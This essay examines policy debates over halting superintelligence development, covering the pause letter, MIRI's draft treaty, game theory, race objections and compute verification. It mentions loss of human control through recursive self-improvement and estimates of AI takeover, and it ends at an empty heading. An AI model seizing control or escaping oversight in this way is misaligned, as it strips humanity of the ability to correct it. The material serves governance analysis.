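# Can the world coordinate to refrain from building AGI?

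## What would it mean to refrain from AGI, and who has called for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual work. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop them, because they fear that people would lose control of such systems and that everyone could die as a result. Others think that no government could stop the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has seemed to hold both views at different times. In June 2022 he wrote that humanity could not simply decide against building AGI, but nine months later he called on the world to make that decision.

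Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three questions: whether stopping would be good, whether governments could technically find and prevent the forbidden work, and whether they are likely to try. A person can consistently believe that stopping would be good and technically feasible but that governments are unlikely to try, which was roughly Yudkowsky's position in 2023.

### What the demands cover

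AGI has no agreed test, and some people hold that it already exists, so a law against "AGI" would lead to disputes over whether products already on sale break it. Campaigners can avoid this problem by focusing on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it does not exist yet. It is also what most of them actually fear. By 2026 most demands concerned either superintelligence or automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design better AI systems.

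The worry about automated research is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next until humans can no longer follow or correct the process. This was the AI company Anthropic's central concern when it revived the idea of a pause on 4 June 2026, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a hostile commentary that found the underlying fear unchanged since 2023. In a letter that July, AI researchers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", Fortune (2026) reported.

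Proposals also differ in how much they would stop, and for how long. A pause stops some AI development for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A halt here means an open-ended international ban on developing more capable AI. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Some proposals are hybrids. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* supports the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would bring in a pause only once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Pacing requires a way to measure speed and agreement on how fast is too fast, and the July letter concedes that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for it.

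### The coordination problem

An invented example shows why two powers might both build a technology that each would prefer nobody built. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 5. Building also carries a probability p of a catastrophe that reduces both payoffs to 0. For simplicity, p is the same whether one side builds or both do. The expected payoffs are therefore the original ones multiplied by (1 − p), except when both halt, because then there is no risk of catastrophe.

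| What the two powers do | Payoffs if p = 0.1 | Payoffs if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 6 each | 6 each |
| One builds, the other halts | 9 to the builder, 0.9 to the other | 5 to the builder, 0.5 to the other |
| Both build | 4.5 each | 2.5 each |

At p = 0.1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. If the other side halts, building yields 9 and halting yields 6; if it builds, building yields 4.5 and halting yields 0.9. Both sides therefore build and get 4.5 each, though each would have got 6 if both had halted. A promise to halt is worth little, since each side would gain by breaking it.

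At p = 0.5, neither side gains by cheating on a joint halt, because building alone yields 5 and a joint halt yields 6. But a side that expects the other to build still does better by building (2.5 against 0.5). This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, a power should halt only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to halt. Inspections matter more here than punishments because each side lacks confidence in the other.

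The game changes at p = 0.4, and halting requires less trust as p rises further. At p = 0.95, a power that thought the other had even a 4 per cent chance of halting would do better to halt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use similar reasoning on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that people who expect countries to cheat on a ban are picturing a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They grant that some state might take that bet, but they claim that the real odds are far worse and that a leader who understood this would not want to build AGI, because they would not want to die.

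But each government acts on its own estimate of p rather than its true value. If Washington puts p at 0.5 and Beijing puts it at 0.1, they face different incentives, and the more sceptical side will cheat.

### From "we can't" to "shut it down"

Yudkowsky's 2022 post "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" explains why he expected AGI to kill everyone. In one item on the list, he argues that even if every powerful actor held back at once, they would delay that outcome but not prevent it. His reasons are that GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, are everywhere, and that researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing what they find, so actors with less and less of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. He guessed that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too.

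He therefore thought somebody had to build an AGI safe enough to use and powerful enough to stop everyone else from building another. He called stopping them a "pivotal act", and his example was an AI that burns all the world's GPUs. He said he did not advocate this and gave it as a rough gauge of the power required.

In 2022 he wrote that restraint only delays matters unless hardware and software progress both come to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". He did not elaborate on this exception at the time.

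The first large public call for restraint asked for far less than refraining from AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a US nonprofit that campaigns on technological risk. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. Other AI work could continue. The letter cited human cloning and changes to the human germline, among others, as precedents for holding back a technology.

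The people who signed the letter included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, AI textbook co-author Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three researchers at DeepMind, one of the labs it addressed. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

Some of the sharpest objections came from scholars whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote listed "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with a few of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned them out, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought the letter drew attention to imagined digital minds and away from what companies were already doing to people.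 DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people did not have.

That objection is about priorities and doesn't settle whether a pause could work. Mitchell also said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, which is a problem for any pause. She was right, because a limit can't be enforced if it can't be measured. Later treaty drafts define their limits by the number of arithmetic operations instead.

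No pause followed. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that AI development was "still charging ahead", though the letter had made it more respectable to voice deep fears about AI. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

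Soares had signed the letter. Yudkowsky refused to, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, and on 29 March 2023 he published his own proposal in TIME. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have exempted AI trained only on biology, but would have dropped that exemption if it complicated matters. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. They would then lower the cap year by year to make up for better algorithms.

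The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. If a country outside the agreement were building a GPU cluster, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Two days later he added that he meant conventional strikes, even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He admitted that striking a country for defying a treaty it had never signed would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

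### Did Yudkowsky change his mind?

Yudkowsky's 2022 argument and his 2023 *TIME* article plainly don't conflict on whether a halt is desirable. On whether one is technically feasible, the *TIME* terms seem to set out what the exception in the 2022 argument would require, rather than retract the argument. Tracking GPUs addresses the objection that "GPUs are everywhere", the falling cap on computing power accounts for improving algorithms, and the threat of airstrikes is meant to stop the next actor in line. In 2022 he had imagined an AI shutting down the world's GPUs, and in 2023 he asked governments to do something close to that by law.

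In his addendum, he said that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. He added that the plan would not be viable if every country had to sign voluntarily, which was why he wanted a coalition willing to use force. He explained that he published it anyway because friends had told him how people outside the industry reacted when they first heard of the risk, which was to suggest that maybe we should not build AGI. This had given him "a tiny flash of hope". Asked about the article that same week, he said that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong.

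His institute, MIRI, then went further than he had. It had spent two decades mostly on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. In a January 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have opened up discussion among policymakers, which offered "a glimmer of hope". MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI one of its objectives. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was more cautious. It said the staff had grown "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments but more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, so part of the appeal of a halt was that relying on alignment looked worse.

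By then, Yudkowsky and Soares had also come to think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. This helps answer the complaint that restraint only delays AGI, because they want a few decades of delay for that work.

The clearest shift on feasibility came with the 2025 book. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares treat hardware as a government's best means of control, because very few firms can make advanced AI chips and training a leading model took more than 100,000 of them. The 2022 post described GPUs as being everywhere, whereas this piece places the ones that matter in a limited number of very large buildings. Both descriptions can be true, since a gaming computer is not a datacentre, but they have opposite implications for policy.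 Yudkowsky and Soares keep the second premise of the 2022 post. They write that better algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips required, so a halt "gets harder every month" and may one day be impossible.

Yudkowsky appears to have changed his demand and, slightly, his estimate of whether anyone would listen. He also came to see chips as a point of control. He had argued that restraint by the leading developers would not amount to a worldwide halt, but he had never claimed that an enforced worldwide halt was physically impossible.

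### The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to show what a response might look like. Its drafters say that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. MIRI's governance researchers have also published a fuller draft agreement.

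The treaty limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP. Countries would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report it and submit the training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse or interrupt the run. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

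The treaty would also control chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. Countries outside the treaty could not own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The Agency could tighten the limits as algorithms improved, and the treaty would restrict research too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the signatories might have to use military force, as a last resort, against a state that continued prohibited AI work.

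*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* answers "Yes" and suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s, as the book does. The treaty's drafters note that their own limit is twice as high. Some readers took this as a ban on ordinary gaming computers. That isn't the intent, but the line between those computers and restricted hardware is less clear than the website implies. One of the treaty's drafters acknowledged in an online discussion that companies sell desktop GPUs for AI work, often with a third or more of a datacentre chip's performance, and expected the treaty to cover them.

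Most critical reviewers disputed the book's thesis. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, wrote that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI capability, an assumption the book barely defends. If progress is gradual, developers get warnings and chances to correct their mistakes. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar complaint and objected to the book's analogy with evolution, which produced humans who do not pursue what it selected them for. AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect what they are making and adjust the training.

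These criticisms are about danger, but they also matter for coordination, because the argument that states would keep such a treaty assumes that their leaders believe p is close to 1. If Collier and MacAskill are right, and leaders come to agree with them, states may again be tempted to build AGI alone. A halt could still be worth having, but it would need much stronger policing.

### What other advocates ask for

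Few of the other campaigns go as far as Yudkowsky on the use of force, and they disagree about what should end a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories include Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argues in *Keep the Future Human* for building narrower AI tools in place of AGI, with controls built into chips that could, for instance, shut them down outside their permitted location. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote an early draft of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026)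 urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. The protest movement PauseAI would consider limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms. Its *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even just in California, could pause the most advanced work, though this holds only while everyone else is far behind. StopAI, whose members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban. The computer scientist David Krueger started a group called Evitable to end what he calls the "reckless race to develop superintelligence", with governments as the enforcers, as he told Merion West for *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, came to support a ban more slowly. He did not sign the March 2023 letter, arguing that if Americans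 stopped, the Chinese would not. Two months later he joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but did not call for a halt to development (Goudarzi, 2023). He signed the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025.

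## Why do many think a halt is impossible or unwise?

The most common objection to a halt is probably still that the Chinese would carry on if Americans stopped, which was Hinton's reason for not signing the 2023 letter. Other critics think that stopping would mean giving up too much, that enforcing a ban would take dangerous amounts of power, or that a pause at the wrong moment would be worse than no pause. Some of these objections contradict each other.

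### A rival will not stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. A country slightly ahead when that began could soon have an economy and weapons that no rival could match. He had little hope for a safety treaty, because a government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that it might never make up a gap of a few months. Cheating would be too tempting, since a state that secretly resumed work might win before the others could respond.

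Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect its lead so that it could use part of it for safety work once the systems became dangerous. He thought a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. He also imagined offering China a deal once America was clearly ahead.

Writers on national security tend to doubt that states would keep a promise to halt. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it thought that states could not verify compliance and that Russia and China would probably not comply. Schmidt has since backed deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

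The strength of the race argument depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States stops alone and China continues at the same speed, an eight-month lead is gone in eight months. By late 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best American models. That gap would allow a short American pause, but not the decades-long one that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

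A short lead can also be a reason to seek a treaty. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs China's cooperation. His group, the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have the country resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

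Nobody knows how fast China would advance without American models to learn from. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. That November, an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap with America. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Chinese developers can advance without American models, they would overtake a paused America fairly soon. If they depend mainly on distillation, a pause in America would slow them too, because they would have no better models to copy, so people who blame distillation most have somewhat less reason to fear a pause.

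The same argument applies to companies. In a report that Fudan University summarised, an AI laboratory argued that a lab which stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer, and proposed that leading labs in several countries pause simultaneously, with verification. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks that critics of lone pauses have attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. If the attempt failed, the company would lose some of its lead, but not all of it. Irving also disputes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that it is easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to simply pause. He argues that such an agreement would commit them to acting on ambiguous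 evidence, which companies seldom do.

None of this works unless the rival is also worried, as the two-power example suggested. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) says the missing pieces are frightening China and frightening the sceptics at home. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, agree that America should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

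### Stopping costs too much, or cannot last

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accelerationist case in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", writing that slowing AI will cause deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". People who are not accelerationists can also expect large benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Matthew Barnett, who took part in a 2023 debate about pausing AI, compared a pause to stopping electricity in 1880. He argues in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that AI will come to drive nearly all growth, so an exception for AI would eventually be an exception for technology as a whole.

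These costs are real, and people who die of curable diseases during a pause can't be compensated later. But most proposals would leave today's AI in use, including in medicine, and would delay the remaining benefits, whereas extinction would prevent them altogether.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects much smaller gains. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that the least productive parts of the economy, many of them run or subsidised by governments, keep growing as a share of the whole and will be slow to use AI well. In a keynote described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he estimated that AI would raise annual growth from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, which after thirty years would make an economy roughly 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. A 14 per cent chance of losing everything would cancel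 the gain in that final year's output, even before counting the lives lost. Cowen's forecast therefore weakens the economic case against a halt, unless one also thinks, as he does, that the danger is small. Explosive growth would make the economic case stronger, but AI capable of producing it would presumably also be more dangerous.

Cowen's point about incentives is harder to answer. He calls AI the "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis, and a government counting on growth from AI to manage its debts won't readily give it up. A reader of Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, favoured an international agreement but feared that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, puts the Trump administration, which worries about growth, and investors first among the groups opposing a slowdown. The pro-growth writer James Pethokoukis has long doubted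 that governments would do much to delay AI, citing political polarisation, competition with China and the weak record of social media regulation, among other reasons. Yet his *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026) carries an item conceding that fear of self-improving AI "might actually lead to a slowdown". Some enthusiasts even want a slowdown, for reasons that Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

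The economist Robin Hanson worries more that a ban would never be lifted. In *this time is always different*, he writes that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average. He knows of no committee that held a change back until it looked good and then allowed it, and says they have typically "just blocked change indefinitely". He adds that the powers needed for a global pause seem "scary huge", and that a pause would teach us little because we learn about AI mostly by using it.

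Hanson's history is too sweeping. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, separates moratoria that people soon lifted from those that became lasting bans, and puts the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the first group. Biologists stopped certain experiments, agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and resumed under them. Barnett still thinks an indefinite AI pause is somewhat plausible and would probably do more harm than good. Hanson's regional evidence is also hard to apply to a worldwide pause. A region that bans a technology can watch its neighbours prosper and change its mind, but a mistaken global ban would be harder to notice because nobody would be using the technology. However, a global ban would also remove the competitive loss behind much of the bad record of regional bans.

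LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a halt could become permanent for economic reasons. AI's recent pace depends on a surge of investment, and if a halt scared investors away for good, progress would depend on the slow improvement of chips. The author would accept a moderate risk of extinction rather than never have superintelligence. Katja Grace (2026), co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that she finds this fear baffling. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, later generations are unlikely to forget about it, and that refusing to stop for this reason is like a burning man refusing water in case he can never get warm again. She is probably right that a halt would not be permanent, but a delay of several decades would still exclude most people now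 alive from the benefits.

The objection about power is stronger. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson says that preventing all irreversible change for centuries would need far more intrusive coordination than preventing "a few exceptional and localized existential risks" such as nuclear war. Policing a limited number of very large datacentres would be closer to the less intrusive case. But if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, enforcing the same ban would mean monitoring a great many people and their research.

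### Is the danger real?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and won't reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of AI. In 2024 he likened regulating superintelligence to demanding rules for transatlantic jets in 1925, before such planes existed. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, joined him in an April 2023 broadcast against the proposed six-month pause. Ng thinks governments should regulate harmful applications, not the underlying technology.

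In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could be as transformative as electricity, but reject the idea that it is something like a separate species. They would rather make society more resilient than keep the technology in few hands. Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) says there are better ways to balance the risks than "shutting down innovation".

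LeCun's comparison works only if AI engineers can learn from early failures, as aircraft designers learned from crashes. Advocates of a halt fear that the first failure could leave no one to learn from it. Dismissing a halt because the technology is far off also requires great confidence about timing. Patel reports that Erdil, a relative sceptic, gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Even a 20 per cent chance is too high to justify that confidence, though it doesn't establish that a halt is wise.

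### A badly timed pause could backfire

A pause can store up progress for later, which people in this debate call an overhang. Suppose the number of available AI chips doubles every year, and better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve every year. If governments ban large training runs for two years but allow chipmaking and research to continue, the first developer to resume has four times as many chips, each four times as useful. Its next run could be effectively sixteen times larger, and society would face changes all at once that would otherwise have come gradually. A commenter on Nora Belrose's 2023 post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* described a milder version, in which progress partly catches up with its old trend, "such that powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened".

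This is a good argument against a badly designed pause, but it is much weaker against one that also restricts chips and research, as MIRI's treaty would. It also conflicts with wolajacy's fear of an investment collapse. Unused chips would pile up only if investors kept buying them in expectation of a restart, and in that case AI would not be lost for a generation.

Belrose's post was part of a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. Nearly all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what would count as a pause, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Several feared that a unilateral pause would give the lead to less careful developers. Critics replied that hardly anyone wanted a pause without a plan for what came next.

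Others accept that a pause could be useful but want to save it for later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die anyway. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. It gives the example of someone who has 40 years left but could expect 1,400 if AI ended ageing. Developing AGI would raise that person's life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 97 per cent, since even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42. Waiting still makes sense when it would reduce the risk quickly enough, so in many of his models the best course, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI fast and then pause briefly before full deployment.

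The 97 per cent figure depends on leaving out future generations and counting every extra year of life equally. Bostrom's fuller models relax the second assumption, but the first is a moral choice, and people who care whether humanity continues will reject it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has often worked with Bostrom, reached a similar view about timing for a different reason. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that he did not support an enforced pause then, because extra time would be worth much more once AI was close to automating its own development.

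Delaying a pause until the final stage of AGI development requires the ability to stop at that point. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" and lists it alongside safety research and risk evaluation as something developers need. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Governments could develop this ability without using it immediately, but they would have to judge when the final stage had begun.

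Paul Christiano thinks it may have begun already. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in autumn 2026. In 2023 his Alignment Research Center was working with the big labs to identify when models would become too unsafe to keep scaling. That October he wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, extending to some hardware, would reduce the risk considerably, but that the world was not united behind one. A pause on large training runs in the West alone might lead to faster catch-up later and drive the work to laxer countries. He preferred commitments to stop when tests showed that a model was more dangerous than a company's precautions could handle. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within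 a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 per cent than 1, and well above 10 if developers went ahead at full speed. He now wants the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the technology midway, and the labs would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes him to want alignment to be ready as well. Christiano still favours a conditional pause by developers over an open-ended world ban, though he seems to see the danger as greater than he did in 2023.

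His argument is a problem for Bostrom's plan, because a developer that arrives quickly with poor security may not be able to slow down once it gets there. It also gives people who fear China a reason to want a pause. The subtitle of Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil quotes another objection: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that starts before the public sees the danger may be too unpopular to last, but Christiano's forecast leaves little time to wait for the public to see it.

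### Can people stop a technology?

Several of these objections rest on the belief that people never give up a useful technology. Grace challenged this belief in "Let's think about slowing down AI", an essay published in December 2022, three months before the pause letter. She thought that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without examining the idea much. She listed technologies that people have slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. For example, US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for almost three decades. She also doubted that everyone has an incentive to build dangerous AI, since nobody would benefit from an AI that killed them.

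Human cloning is one of the better cases for her side. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, showing that primates can be cloned. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. This restraint has held without a binding world treaty or a federal ban in the United States.

But countries gave up little by refraining from human cloning. Cloning often fails or produces sick animals, most people find the idea of cloning humans repellent, and no army or large industry needs it. Frontier AI already earns its developers large revenues and has obvious military uses. Cloning is therefore evidence that countries can hold back from a technology they don't much want. Advocates of a halt hope to make leaders see superintelligence the same way, by persuading them that it would kill them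 too.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning that states can secretly break a ban they have agreed to. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of workers, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

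AI should be easier to police than biological weapons in one respect, because a cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, while a bioweapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. But AI is harder to police in that a stolen model can be copied in full and run elsewhere, and there is much more to gain from it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because its military saw little use for them, and the Soviet Union still violated the ban that followed.

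## Could a halt be verified and enforced?

Most plans for policing a halt start with oversight of chips, an approach researchers call compute governance. Algorithms and datasets are easy to copy, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips that somebody has to make, ship and power.

Few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines this requires, and two or three firms dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could monitor this supply chain fairly easily, though China is building its own.

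Large clusters also use a lot of electricity. One Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts even without cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines that supply such a site. An owner could bury the lines, but the images would probably show the digging.

### MIRI's draft agreement

A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team contains the full text of an agreement. The agreement has the same numerical limits as the treaty on the book's website, but it is more specific about who would check them.

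The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body that does the daily work. Each would also do its own verification, because neither is likely to trust an agency's findings about the other.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute. Further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, because the weights of many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its data as well as its code, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

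Countries would have the same 120 days to move clusters of more than 16 H100s into declared sites. They would also register the chips, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips and run existing AI models on them. Inspectors would watch the sites continuously, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they could not tell whether a cluster was doing something prohibited, its owner would have to switch it off.

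The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, even by the drafters' own estimates. They expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the rest. A cluster of each size would need roughly that long to complete a banned run.

The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps people train it outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

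A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no such veto. However, no country has yet used that convention's challenge inspections.

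If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. The Council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate strike. It is hard to imagine either superpower keeping that promise after an attack on its own soil.

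A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Few states have accepted terms like these, and the drafters acknowledge that the terms go beyond the precedents they found.

### What a limit on cluster size achieves

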